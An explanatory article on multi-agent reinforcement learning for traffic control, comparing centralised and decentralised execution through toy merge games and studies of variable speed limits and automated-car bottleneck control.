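# Centralised and decentralised execution in multi-agent reinforcement learning for traffic control

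## Who decides, and with what information

Traffic control systems aim to reduce delay and crashes by setting signal timings, the speed limits on roadside and overhead signs and, more recently, the speeds of some automated cars. Wang, Abdulhai and Sanner (2022), in *A Critical Review of Traffic Signal Control and A Novel Unified View*, cite an estimate that congestion cost the Toronto and Hamilton area $6 billion a year as of 2008. SCATS and SCOOT, two systems from around 1980 that adjust signals to live traffic, still run in cities around the world. Reinforcement learning is a newer approach, in which a program learns a control rule by trial and error, usually in a simulator. Multi-agent reinforcement learning extends it to many decision-makers at once, and each signal, speed-limit gantry and automated car in a road network can be one of them.

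In centralised execution, one controller gathers information from the whole network and commands every device, while in decentralised execution each device acts on what its own sensors detect. "Execution" means running the finished system, as distinct from training it. The choice affects cost, because a central controller needs a communication link to every device it commands, and it affects what happens when a link or a computer fails. It also affects coordination, because merging cars and neighbouring signals often do best when they take different actions at the same moment, and they need some way to arrange this.

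### One traffic light

In reinforcement learning at a single intersection, the agent, or decision-maker, is the signal's controller. Every few seconds it reads the state of the intersection, meaning how many cars are queueing on each approach, which direction has green, and how long it has been green. It then picks an action. In the simplest scheme that Wang and colleagues describe, it either extends the current green or changes to the next phase, inserting the yellow and all-red intervals whenever it changes. A few seconds later it receives a reward, a number that scores the result, such as minus the number of cars waiting.

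An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. Researchers write it as π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in state s. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest total reward over time, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow each action in each state, and corrects it after every step. Suppose the estimate for "change" in some state is −40. The light changes and nine cars are waiting afterwards, so the reward is −9, and the best estimate available in the new state is −25. With γ = 0.9, this step gives a new estimate of −9 + 0.9 × (−25) = −31.5. This is 8.5 higher than the old estimate, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves the old estimate a tenth of the way, to −39.15. After many thousands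 of corrections the estimates settle, and the light takes the action with the higher estimate. Actor-critic methods train two neural networks together. The actor is the policy, and the critic predicts how well things will go. Training makes an action more likely when the result is better than the critic predicted.

Both methods assume that the same action in the same state will keep producing the same distribution of results. If that distribution changes, corrections based on earlier results become unreliable.

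### Many agents, each with part of the view

With several agents the standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by these parts:

- a set of n agents, for example n signals;
- a set of states s, each a full description of the traffic, which no single agent sees;
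- for each agent i, a set of actions aᵢ. A joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ) lists what all of them do at one moment, and the entries may differ;
- transition probabilities T(s, a, s′), the chance that joint action a turns state s into state s′;
- one reward R(s, a), the same for every agent, which makes the problem cooperative;
- for each agent, a set of observations oᵢ, and the probability of each combination of observations given the joint action and the new state;
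- a horizon (the number of steps) or a discount factor.

In a network of two signals a few hundred metres apart, the state includes every car on both approaches and on the link between them. Each signal's detectors cover only its own stop lines, so neither detects the platoon that the other has just released, yet both receive the same reward, based on the delay across the pair.

Because a single observation can be so incomplete, a policy in a Dec-POMDP may in principle use the agent's whole history of observations and actions. Designers often use only the latest observation. Amato warns that such memoryless policies can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the history, although they do well when the current observation contains what matters. A counter of how long a car has been standing still is a simple compromise, since it adds a little history to the current observation.

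Solving a Dec-POMDP exactly is infeasible at any realistic size. Suppose each of the two signals has two actions, its detector returns one of two readings (long queue or short), and the episode lasts five decisions. Each signal can then face 31 different histories, which gives it 2³¹ possible fixed policies, and the pair has 2⁶², about 4.6 billion billion. The computation needed to solve a fully observed problem grows only polynomially with its size, while for a Dec-POMDP it grows roughly doubly exponentially in the worst case. Learning methods are therefore used to find good policies rather than exact solutions.

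### Three arrangements

Researchers sort the methods by what information goes into training and what goes into acting. The form of the policy shows the difference best.

Centralised training with centralised execution (CTCE) uses a single policy, π(a₁, …, aₙ | s), which takes in the pooled information and outputs the joint action of all agents. Donatus, Ter and Udekwe (2025), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, credit it with the best coordination but regard it as impractical in many real settings because of the communication load and the single point of failure.

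Under centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), each of the n agents has its own policy, πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ), which chooses actions from that agent's observations. Training may use any information available in the simulator, including the full state and the other agents' actions.

Decentralised training with decentralised execution (DTDE) produces policies of the same form as centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ), but each agent learns only from its own observations, its own actions and the reward. Someone inspecting the finished controllers could not tell which method had trained them.

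Amato shortens centralised training and execution to CTE, and decentralised training and execution to DTE. He says that centralised training for decentralised execution (CTDE) has no formal definition, and interprets it broadly as the use of any information or coordination during learning that is not available afterwards.

### Learning while the others learn

Two automated cars at a merge are enough to show why separate learning is difficult. The example comes from Vinitsky, Lichtle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Mixed Autonomy Traffic Flow With Decentralized Autonomous Vehicles and Multi-Agent RL*, who trained cars to relieve a simulated bottleneck modelled on the San Francisco-Oakland Bay Bridge. They also reduced the problem to a single decision. Each car either goes or waits. If both go, congestion forms and each car gets a reward of 1. If exactly one goes, traffic flows and both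 cars get 2, including the one that waited. If neither goes, nothing moves and both get 0. (In a variant, a car stops earning once it has left the road, which creates a separate problem of incentives.)

Suppose two cars learn independently, and each starts by choosing at random, with equal probability, whether to go or wait. Going then gives an average reward of 1.5 and waiting gives 1, so both cars switch to always going, and each gets 1. But when the other car always goes, waiting gives 2. If both cars update their policies at once, both wait and get 0. When the other car always waits, going gives 2, so both go again. Each car's estimate is correct when the car makes it, but becomes outdated as soon as the other car changes its policy based on its own estimate.

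This is called non-stationarity. An agent's surroundings keep changing because the other agents are learning too. Practical algorithms take small steps and rarely cycle so neatly, but the danger remains. *ACPO* (Matsunaga, Na and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-player game with the same structure, in which each player gains by switching alone but the team loses 10 if both switch at once. Methods that learn from stored experience have a further difficulty, because the other agents no longer behave as they did when the samples were stored. Vinitsky and colleagues call such samples stale, but they used a method of this kind and were surprised that it worked.

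The usual remedy is a centralised critic. Each agent keeps its own actor πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ), while the critic uses information the actors don't have to estimate V(s) or Q(s, a₁, …, aₙ), in the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). At the merge, such a critic learns four values, one for each combination of the two cars' moves. These values stay correct whatever the other car is learning, because its move is one of the inputs. With a pair of signals, the critic can account for side effects. If the upstream signal clears its queue by sending cars into a link that is already full, its own detectors show an improvement, but a critic that observes both intersections gives the action a lower value. Engineers discard the critic after training.

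In problems longer than one step, a centralised critic is only a partial solution, because it has to predict future rewards under the agents' current policies, which still change. Its advantage over separate critics is also smaller than its popularity suggests. Amato reports that the two kinds are equivalent in theory under mild assumptions and often perform similarly in practice, and that the centralised kind sometimes does worse because it can have too much input to handle. When agents see little, a critic that uses only the true state and ignores their histories can push training in the wrong direction. The benefit of joint training in traffic therefore needs to be measured case by case.

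### Four questions the labels run together

Authors use the terms CTCE, CTDE and DTDE in conflicting ways, so it helps to ask four separate questions about any system: what information it uses in training, what information it uses when running, where the computation physically takes place, and whether the agents may act differently from one another.

The labels are most confusing when they describe training. In parameter sharing, a very common technique, all agents use copies of one neural network and every agent's experience updates the same weights. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this centralised training, although no component combines observations from different agents. Amato classifies it as CTDE because the agents have to share a network while they learn. Vinitsky and colleagues used much the same method for their cars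 and described them as independent learners. All three descriptions are defensible, so a reader cannot tell from the label alone what information the training program had access to.

The information a system uses while running matters more on the road, because it determines which sensors and communication links have to work. Amato points out that the Multi-Agent Transformer, a network that picks actions for one agent after another, needs central execution or constant communication, because each action depends on the other agents' observations and on the actions already chosen. Papers often still present it as a CTDE method. Other systems fall between central and decentralised execution. Some of Vinitsky and colleagues' decentralised cars, for example, received a vehicle count and average speeds for the bottleneck. This aggregate state (a summary of traffic over an area) would have to come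 from detectors or cameras along the road.

The location of the computer is a separate question from what information each agent uses. A traffic management centre could run a thousand copies of a signal controller on one server and give each copy data only from the detectors at its own intersection. Judged by the form of the policy, this is decentralised execution, although a power cut at the centre would still stop all thousand. Conversely, if every agent receives the full state, each can compute the entire joint action on its own processor and carry out only its own part. Amato calls this decentralisation trivial, provided that all the agents hold the same joint policy. Agents that learned separately may hold different ones, and when two joint actions are equally good, one agent may follow the first while another follows the second.

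A controller with a free choice of joint action can command one car to go and another to wait, while a controller that issues a common action gives every agent in a group the same command. Vinitsky and colleagues note that earlier work on bottlenecks mostly used a single controller, which sent commands through variable speed limits or centrally coordinated platoons. A speed limit that applies to a whole stretch of road is a common action.

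The phrase "one shared policy" can mean either one joint controller, π(a₁, …, aₙ | s), that takes a single input covering all agents and outputs all their actions, or n copies of one network, π_θ(aᵢ | oᵢ), with common weights θ. Vinitsky and colleagues' "shared controller" is the second kind. Each car runs the network on its own observations, so two cars in different positions can act differently. In *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) write the joint behaviour of such copies as a product, π_θ(a₁ | o₁) × … × π_θ(aₙ | oₙ), which means that, given the observations, each copy draws its action independently of the others.

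### The merge, solved four ways

In the two-car merge example, the reward depends on these distinctions. A central controller that gives both cars the same action can send both or hold both. Sending both is better and earns a reward of 1.

Now give each car a copy of the same rule, and suppose the two have identical observations, so that nothing tells them apart. If the rule is deterministic they do the same thing and earn at most 1. A random rule does better. Let each car go with probability p, independently of the other. Both go with probability p², exactly one goes with probability 2p(1 − p), and the average reward is

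p² + 2 × 2p(1 − p) = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Both cars then go with probability 4/9, exactly one goes with probability 4/9, and neither goes with probability 1/9.

Neither car can improve on this by itself, because against a partner that goes two thirds of the time, going and waiting both give an average reward of exactly 4/3. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) shows that this holds generally for such symmetric solutions, and that many of them are unstable once agents may change together and in different directions. The merge solution is one of the unstable ones, since the average reward rises to 5/3 if one car always goes and the other goes a third of the time.

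So the cars have to behave differently, and giving each its own network is one of several ways to achieve this. In plain gradient training on the two probabilities, any small gap between the cars widens until one always goes and the other always waits, which earns the full reward of 2. Fu and colleagues proved the corresponding result for the similar XOR game, in which two players score 1 if their actions differ and 0 otherwise. Separate policies learn an optimal solution to that game, while a single shared policy can never average more than one half.

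Copies of one network can also reach a reward of 2 if their inputs differ. When each car can tell from its position whether it is ahead, the same rule, "go if ahead, otherwise wait", produces two different actions. *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proves that one network can be optimal for all agents if no two of them can ever receive the same observation. Sensor errors lower the reward gradually. If each car independently misjudges the order with probability e, the average reward is 2 − 3e(1 − e), which is 1.73 for a 10% error rate. When both cars are wrong, they swap places and still receive 2.

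Cars without any such cue can break the tie with a message. In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026), each agent draws a random number and broadcasts it, and the team is ordered by these numbers. The agents solved the XOR game every time, while deterministic methods succeeded about half the time. The method requires a working radio link at every step.

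A joint controller needs none of these devices. It sends one car and holds the other, and it receives a reward of 2 without any information about either car.

| Arrangement | What the cars do | Best average reward |
|---|---|---|
| One controller, common action | Both go | 1 |
| Copies of one random rule, identical observations | Each goes with probability 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Separate cars that can tell who is ahead | The one ahead goes, the other waits | 2 |
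| One controller, free joint action | One goes on command | 2 |

### When the centre is at least as good

The bottom row reflects a general result, that the best joint policy cannot score lower than the best decentralised one. A controller that receives every agent's observations can compute what any set of local policies π₁ to πₙ would do and issue the same commands, so every decentralised solution is also available to it. This is why *MARLEM* (2026), a simulation framework for local energy markets, treats CTCE as a theoretical upper bound. Separate agents may still reach that bound, as the cars that know their order do.

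In practice, the first of the argument's conditions to fail is usually timing, because information that arrives late describes traffic that has already moved on. *Can Decentralized Control Outperform Centralized?* (Ballotta, Jovanović and Schenato, 2021) studies networks in which delay grows with the number of communication links. If delay grows fast enough, a controller that communicates only with its nearest neighbours can outperform a fully connected one. The paper models simple agents trying to reach agreement, which are very different from a street grid, but the trade-off between more information and fresher information also applies to traffic control.

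The result also concerns the best possible policy, which training may never find. The number of joint actions multiplies with each added agent, so a central learner can easily end up with a worse policy than a set of simple local rules. Matsunaga and colleagues list traffic signals among the systems for which centralised control is generally unsuitable, because of the number of joint actions and the communication overhead. Their judgement is about practicality and does not contradict the bound.

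The proof also assumes that the controller can choose any joint action. A controller that must give every car the same action cannot imitate local policies that tell different cars to do different things, so the proof fails at its first step. At the merge, such a controller would earn 1 even with exact, undelayed positions and speeds for both cars, while two cars that have no information about each other and each act on the flip of a biased coin average 4/3. The restriction does no harm when the best joint action is the same for every car, for example when all cars on a stretch of road should slow to the same speed.

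## One speed command for every car on a stretch of road

The most familiar shared action in traffic control is the variable speed limit, which a traffic centre sets on the signs above a stretch of motorway.

Equal speeds help mainly because they reduce braking. A car at 110 km/h that meets a queue moving at 30 km/h needs about 108 metres to slow to that speed, braking at 4 metres per second squared, while a car at 60 km/h needs 26 metres. Drivers who have already slowed down brake more gently, so the drivers behind them have less to react to, and a wave of braking is less likely to travel back through the traffic. Cars at similar speeds also have fewer reasons to change lanes.

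Field tests partly support this. According to the review in *Joint Dynamic Lane Reversal and Variable Speed Limit Control* (2026), field data showed that advisory speed signs barely changed how many cars a freeway could carry but made the flow steadier. Engineers on a Dutch freeway tested SPECIALIST, an algorithm that lowers speed limits to dissolve travelling shock waves. It was effective against shock waves but less so against other kinds of congestion.

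### Twelve speeds for a German motorway

*Self-Regulating Cars* (Bhardwaj, Asim and colleagues, 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence) replaces the signs with a central service that broadcasts a speed to a phone or on-board device in every car. This is centralised training with centralised execution (CTCE) on roads without traffic lights.

The control problem arises because adding cars to a road increases the flow, the number of cars that pass each hour, only until the road reaches its critical density. Beyond that, the cars obstruct each other and the flow falls. Bhardwaj and colleagues first wrote a simple rule by hand for two roads that merge into one. Suppose 40 cars a minute arrive at the merge, 30 leave, and the road beyond it has room for only 5 more before it reaches critical density. The rule multiplies the speed on both feeder roads by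 (5 + 30) / 40 = 0.875, which lowers a speed of 60 km/h to 52.5 km/h.

In simulation, this rule got more cars through a single-lane merge than several kinds of traffic signal, and traffic took longer to jam. It worked less well under heavy load because it does not account for drivers slowing down at a merge to judge whether a gap is safe. Its performance also changed with the number of lanes and the layout of the junction. These weaknesses led to the use of reinforcement learning.

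They cut the road into 12 super-segments, each two to three kilometres long. They made these by hand, joining the much shorter pieces found in digital maps and putting the boundaries at junctions and other natural breaks. A long stretch smooths out the effect of one driver braking and makes the relation between density and flow visible.

Once a minute the agent reads five numbers for each super-segment: density, average speed, average gap between cars, and the rates at which cars enter and leave. The 60 numbers for all the super-segments form the aggregate state. The agent then chooses a maximum speed of 30, 45 or 60 km/h for each super-segment, which applies to every car in it. There are only three options so that human drivers could follow the commands as well as automated cars.

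Each car treats the command as a maximum speed and otherwise drives as usual, slowing when the car ahead slows. The number of commands doesn't grow with the traffic. Bhardwaj and colleagues contrast this with schemes in which cars coordinate by messaging each other, where the number of messages grows faster than the number of cars. Measuring density would be harder on a real road than in the simulator, which supplies exact values, because a service that relied on phones would detect only the cars that take part.

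The reward for each super-segment is proportional to its average speed, minus a large fixed penalty whenever its density exceeds 0.3. With made-up weights of 1 point per km/h and a penalty of 100, a stretch moving at 50 km/h with density below 0.3 scores 50, and a jammed stretch moving at 15 km/h scores −85. The total reward is the sum over all 12 super-segments.

To justify rewarding speed, the paper gives the flow in a lane as v / (d₀ + vT), where d₀ is the spacing between stationary cars and T is the time gap that drivers keep. This always increases with v, so below the critical density a faster stretch also carries more cars. The increase is modest. With d₀ = 7 metres and T = 1.5 seconds, a full lane carries 1,538 cars an hour at 30 km/h and 1,875 at 60. Slowing a full lane therefore loses little flow, but it also does little to hold back cars heading for a merge, whereas a red light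 would stop them. The argument also needs a steady supply of arriving cars, which the paper assumes. Without it, an almost empty stretch at 60 km/h would score as well as a busy one.

Three speeds on 12 super-segments make 3¹², or 531,441, possible joint actions. The agent avoids listing them by estimating a separate value for each speed on each super-segment, 36 values in all. It uses deep Q-learning, which is the method described for the single traffic light with a neural network in place of the table. The training formula that Bhardwaj and colleagues give updates each value using only the reward of its own super-segment. If the agent slows one stretch to keep the next from jamming, the first stretch's reward falls and the benefit counts only towards the second's. Although the controller uses all the information and issues every command, it therefore learns much as 12 separate learners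 would.

### What the simulation showed

The test road is a stretch of motorway at Mainz, Germany, carrying eastbound morning traffic. Cars join at four junctions, each adding between 1,500 and 6,000 cars an hour, and all leave over one bridge. The simulator, PTV Vissim, simulates each car individually. Each run lasted 2,500 seconds (about 42 minutes), and the results are averages of five runs.

Two versions of the controller were tested, one trained on heavy traffic and the other on light traffic. The second version chose from slightly different speeds (20, 40 or 60 km/h) and was tested on a heavy traffic pattern it had not encountered in training.

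| Average result | No control | Trained on heavy traffic | Trained on light traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars that finished their trip | 2,227 | 2,338 | 2,292 |
| Cars still waiting to enter | 1,723 | 1,548 | 1,644 |
| Average speed (km/h) | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.1 |
| Stops per car | 15.2 | 15.9 | 14.5 |
| Time standing still per car (s) | 226 | 306 | 252 |
| Delay per car (s) | 571 | 527 | 499 |
| Time in the network per car (s) | 780 | 793 | 783 |

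The paper's headline figures are 5% more throughput, 13% less delay and 3% fewer stops, but neither of its controllers achieved all three. The version trained on heavy traffic produced the throughput gain but raised the total number of stops by 9%. The reductions in delay and stops came from the version trained on light traffic.

The fall in delay comes mostly from how the simulator measures it. Vissim counts delay against the time a trip would take at the car's desired speed, and the controller lowers the desired speed. A car that takes ten minutes over three kilometres is seven minutes late if its desired speed is 60 km/h, but only four minutes late if it is 30 km/h. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore warn that raw delays are not directly comparable. In their results, cars spent almost exactly as long on the road under the version trained on light traffic as they did without control, but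 subtracting the delay from the time in the network gives an ideal trip of 284 seconds under that version and 209 seconds without control.

The better controller increased throughput slightly. Of the roughly 6,000 cars that tried to use the road, 37% finished their trip with no control and 39% with the better controller. The motorway was badly congested in every run, with cars averaging 13 km/h.

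The comparison methods were weak. Three of them put traffic signals into the motorway network, with equal green times, green times proportional to traffic, or staggered greens, and all three got fewer cars through than no control at all. Adaptive ramp meters (signals that control how fast cars join a motorway) were left out because they need new hardware. The Mainz results also lack two software-only options, a fixed lower speed limit and the paper's own hand-written rule. It is therefore unclear how much of the 5% required learning.

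The benefit depends heavily on the penetration rate, the share of cars that obey the speed command. About 2,270 cars finished their trip at 75%, 2,250 at 50% and 2,220 at 25%, which is no better than the 2,227 without control. The paper emphasises the steady upward trend, but most of the benefit appears only when nearly every car obeys. It also acknowledges that drivers who ignore the commands can gain an advantage over those who obey.

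### The 2018 bottleneck controller

A common speed command can change how fast cars arrive at a merge but not which car goes first, and this was the failure in the two-car merge game. An earlier central controller reached a partial solution by sharing each command among a smaller group of cars.

In *Lagrangian Control through Deep-RL*, Vinitsky, Parvate and colleagues (2018) used automated cars to relieve a bottleneck on a simulated Bay Bridge, where four lanes merge into two and then into one. "Lagrangian" means that the control travels with the cars, unlike a roadside sign, which acts at one place. *From sim-to-real* (Vinitsky, 2022) fully specifies the version of the task that the group released as a public benchmark.

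The controller observed 141 numbers, which covered the average position and speed of the human-driven cars in each lane of each stretch of road, the average position and speed of the automated cars on each stretch, and the number of cars that had left the bottleneck in the last five seconds. It issued 20 commands, each raising or lowering the maximum speed of all the automated cars in one lane of one stretch. The reward was the outflow over the last five seconds. Human drivers received no commands, but those stuck behind an automated car had to slow down when it did.

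The number of automated cars on the road keeps changing, but a standard neural network has a fixed number of outputs. Vinitsky's group therefore assigned one output to each stretch of road, and every automated car on that stretch followed the same speed command.

Flow's own project page, *Bottleneck Control* (2018), reports a 25% increase in outflow at a penetration rate of 10% when many cars are arriving. This was about as good as the ramp metering used on the real bridge. In the benchmark version, with 1,900 cars an hour arriving, outflow rose from 1,023 cars an hour without control to between 1,167 and 1,360 with control, a gain of 14% to 33% across four training methods. Results varied widely from run to run, with standard deviations of 200 or more. Vinitsky (2019), in *Autonomous vehicles for social good*, puts the gain at 35%.

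These gains, made with only one car in ten under control, are much larger than those at Mainz. The two studies use different simulators and roads, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the form of the command is a likely reason for the gap. The 2018 controller could give different lanes different speeds, so it learned to make the lanes take turns, as a traffic light would, although the cars within each lane still had to act alike.

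One of the training methods went as far as blocking a lane. Outflow rose because fewer cars were at the merge, but the drivers in the blocked lane had to wait. The reward counted only the cars that got through, so it did not penalise this delay.

Central learning also did worse in the benchmark as the road grew. A larger version has twice the traffic and 40 commands, and Vinitsky describes it as two copies of the small bottleneck. Running the best small controller on each half would give about 2,720 cars an hour, but the best result from training one controller for the whole road was 2,324. A joint policy at least as good as the two halves must exist, but training did not find it. Vinitsky considers full centralisation unlikely to be possible on real road networks, and the group's next study let each car make its own decisions.

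### One agent for each segment

*Large-scale traffic control using autonomous vehicles and decentralized deep reinforcement learning* (Maske, Chu and Kalabic, 2019) assigns one agent to each segment of road, an arrangement between a single controller and one agent per car. Each agent commands the automated cars on its segment and has no link to its neighbours. To make up for this, it observes an area 20% larger than the one it controls, so it can see what the next agent's cars are doing. Maske et al. point out that such an agent could work next to a segment that runs on a different system.

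The agent's input is three successive coarse pictures of the road, which let it infer motion. Each pixel covers an area roughly the size of a car and records how much of that area automated and human-driven cars occupy. For each automated car, the agent outputs a following distance and a choice of lane, so two cars on the same segment can receive different commands. It has a fixed number of output slots, and any automated car beyond that number gets no command.

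In a small test, four automated and twelve human-driven cars circled a two-lane oval 793 metres long, and one human-driven car braked to a stop in the right lane for most of a minute. A single agent, on the quarter of the track where the car stopped, reduced the delay and freed the cars behind sooner. Putting an agent on each quarter worked better still, because the agent just upstream sped up two of its automated cars and slowed a third, which one speed command for all three could not have done. The agents on the other two quarters contributed nothing, because they were too far from the blockage to affect their own rewards. The same car stopped at the same moment in every episode, so the experiment does not show how the agents would handle a blockage elsewhere.

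Weaving sections, where cars joining the motorway cross the paths of cars about to leave it, need separate commands for similar reasons. A single speed does not open a gap in one lane for cars from the next. *Coordinated Lane-Level Variable Speed Limits and Ramp Metering for Successive Weaving Segments* (2026) uses several agents that set a limit for each lane and control the ramp signals. Some operators rule this out by requiring the same speed across all lanes, as on Interstate 24 in Tennessee.

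### When the command is wrong

A mistake by a central controller reaches every car on the stretch at the same time. Suppose a faulty density reading leads the Mainz controller to command 60 km/h on a stretch that ends in a stationary queue. The cars should not drive into the queue, because the command is only a ceiling and each car's own collision avoidance keeps working. Vinitsky describes a fail-safe of this kind that traffic simulators include. It calculates the highest speed from which a car could still stop if the car ahead braked as hard as possible, and limits the car to that speed. With a one-second reaction time and braking at 4.5 metres per second squared, the safe speed is 54 km/h when a stationary car is 40 metres ahead and 35 km/h when it is 20 metres ahead, so the command of 60 has no effect at these distances. Maske and colleagues sent following distances and lane requests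 instead of controlling the pedals directly, to keep each car's safety features in place.

Collision avoidance only handles the car ahead, so a speed command that is too low can still cause trouble with the traffic behind. In *Coordinating Actors via Learning for Lagrangian Systems (CALLS)*, Sprinkle, Work and colleagues (2024) tested cars that obey the variable speed limits on Interstate 24, and found that the recommended speeds felt too slow next to the faster surrounding traffic. They want a controller that follows the limit when it can and keeps up with the traffic when it has to. The boundaries between super-segments at Mainz raise a similar problem. If one stretch drops from 60 to 30 km/h in a single update, the cars on it slow together, but the cars entering from upstream arrive at twice their speed.

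A safety guard can restrict the controller's commands. The Mainz menu does this implicitly, since even a fault can only produce one of three speeds. In the weaving-section design, the agents make only small corrections to a separate planner's commands, and a final step cuts the result to physical limits before it reaches the signs. Both guards block absurd values, but they still allow a command of 60 km/h towards a queue, because that speed is within the limits.

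A common speed command fails differently from many copies of one network, each running on a car's own observations. Suppose each of 100 cars has a wrong command 1% of the time. On average, one car is wrong at any moment under either arrangement. With a common command, all 100 are wrong together 1% of the time, and none is wrong otherwise. If the cars erred independently, more than five would be wrong at once in only about one moment in two thousand. Copies fall between these cases. They have the same flaws because they share the same weights, but a flaw affects only the cars whose inputs trigger it. An odd gap in front of one car affects that car alone, while heavy rain on every sensor may affect them all.

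A speed error shared by every car can be less disruptive than the same error by one car if the speed is too low, but it is more dangerous if the speed is too high. If all 100 cars drive at 45 km/h when 60 would have been right, each loses about 50 seconds over 2.5 km, but they all move at the same speed. If one car drives at 45 while the other 99 drive at 60, others have to brake or change lanes. When traffic is approaching a queue too fast, a few cars that slow down early also slow the cars behind them, and a common command removes that protection.

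Controllers that use the same rule and the same input also act in unison when nothing has gone wrong. In their 2020 study of the same bottleneck, Vinitsky and colleagues used traffic lights as a comparison. All the lights set their timing with the same formula, using the same count of cars in the bottleneck. At a target of 1,440 cars an hour over four lanes, each light would show green for 4 seconds in every 20, enough for two cars. If the lights worked in step, eight cars would enter together and then none for 16 seconds. Vinitsky and colleagues offset the lights by two seconds to prevent this. Some of the automated cars also received a vehicle count, and an error in it would have reached all of those cars at once, although each made its own decisions.

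## Automated cars that each decide when to enter a merge

The 2018 controller sent one speed command to all the automated cars in a lane. In 2020 the group that developed it returned to the simulated Bay Bridge without a central controller. Each automated car set its own acceleration and decided when to enter the merge. Vinitsky and colleagues published the journal version in 2023. They treated each automated car as a moving traffic light, because a car that stops at the entrance also holds back the cars queueing behind it.

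### How a merge loses capacity

Past the toll booths, the real bridge narrows from 15 lanes to 8 and then to 5. The simulated version narrows from four lanes to two and then to one, and cars take turns at each merge. The first tests measured the road's capacity without control, at arrival rates from 400 to 3,500 cars an hour. Below 2,300 cars an hour, the road did not jam, so the outflow kept up with the arrivals. Above 2,500, it almost always jammed, and the outflow fell to about 1,550.

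A jammed merge passes fewer cars than it did just before it jammed, an effect engineers call capacity drop. The jam therefore outlasts the rush that caused it. Suppose arrivals peak at 2,600 cars an hour and then fall to 2,000. The merge could have carried 2,000 before the peak, but now it passes only 1,550, so the queue grows by 450 cars an hour. The queue shrinks only while arrivals are below 1,550. A controller can prevent the drop by holding cars back at the entrance before too many are inside.

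The fall from 2,300 to 1,550 is a loss of about a third. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (Wang, He and Li, 2026) cites losses of 3% to 20% for real weaving sections. A controller therefore probably has more to recover on the simulated bridge than at a real merge, and its percentage gains may not carry over.

### What each car observes and does

Between 20 and 200 automated cars were on the road at once, depending on the penetration rate. Each ran a copy of the same network, which had two hidden layers and output only the car's acceleration, from braking at 4.5 metres per second squared to speeding up at 2.6. The network controlled the cars only on the stretch just before the merge. Elsewhere the simulator's standard driver model controlled them, as it did the human-driven cars everywhere. No car could change lanes.

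Every car knew its own speed and position and how long it had been standing still. Beyond that, the group defined three kinds of observation:

- **Radar:** the speed and distance of the nearest car ahead and behind in each lane. Cameras, radar and GPS on the car could supply this.
- **Minimal:** the speed and distance of the car directly ahead, the number of cars in the bottleneck, and the waiting time that a hand-written rule would recommend.
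- **Aggregate:** the number of cars in the bottleneck, plus the average speeds on the stretch before it, inside it and after it.

The minimal set still requires detectors or cameras at the bottleneck to count the cars there. Only a car that uses radar alone needs no equipment on the road.

### One reward for every car

At each step, every automated car received the same reward, the number of cars that had just left the road divided by 50. This reward measures what the designers wanted to improve, but a car can learn very little from it about its own part in the result. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. A car that enters the merge gets no reward from that decision for 20 steps or more, and by then many other cars have acted too.

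A jam makes the problem worse, because clearing it requires many cars to hold back together for a while. One car that waits alone barely changes the inflow, so it gets no evidence that waiting works.

One remedy is to estimate what would have happened if a single car had acted differently. Cohen, Teng and colleagues (2021), in *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a version called the counterfactual baseline. The credit for agent i is

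Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ | oᵢ) Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, a′)),

where the sum runs over the agent's possible actions a′, and a₋ᵢ stands for what all the other agents actually did. The second term is the average result if agent i had drawn its action again while everyone else kept theirs.

Suppose each car in the two-car merge game with equal rewards goes half the time. Car 1 goes, car 2 waits, and both receive 2. If car 1 had drawn again while car 2 still waited, it would have gone half the time (reward 2) and waited half the time (reward 0), for an average of 1, so its credit is 2 − 1 = 1. If car 2 had drawn again while car 1 still went, it would have gone half the time (reward 1) and waited half the time (reward 2), for an average of 1.5, so its credit is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. Both cars chose well, but car 1 gets more credit because neither car would have moved if it had waited.

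The bridge study used TD3, an actor-critic method for single agents, without a centralised critic or a baseline of this kind. To make learning more stable, TD3 keeps two reward predictions and uses the lower one, updates the policy less often than the predictions, and adds a little noise to the actions it evaluates.

None of these additions deals with non-stationarity. TD3 learns from a store of 100,000 past samples, which become outdated as the policy changes, and each update to the shared network changes the behaviour of every automated car at once.

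Training was unstable mainly when many of the cars were automated. At a penetration rate of 10%, most training runs settled on a good policy, but at 40% the reward swung rapidly. For each setting, the group trained from 35 different random seeds and published the outflow from the best run. They suggested that a centralised critic might make training steadier.

### Why cars learned to wait

When everyone receives the same reward all the time, each car's interest matches the group's. On an open road, though, a car's reward stops when it leaves, and Vinitsky and colleagues noticed that this changes the game. In the two-car merge, a car that goes alone is no longer there to collect for the traffic it has freed:

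| | Car 2 goes | Car 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 goes** | 1 each | car 1 gets 0, car 2 gets 2 |
| **Car 1 waits** | car 1 gets 2, car 2 gets 0 | 0 each |

If the other car goes with probability q, going earns q on average and waiting earns 2q, so waiting is better whenever q is above 0. When q is 0, both choices earn 0, so two cars that have both learned to wait have no incentive to start moving, even though the road ahead is empty. In the game with equal rewards, a car would earn 2 by going if the other always waited.

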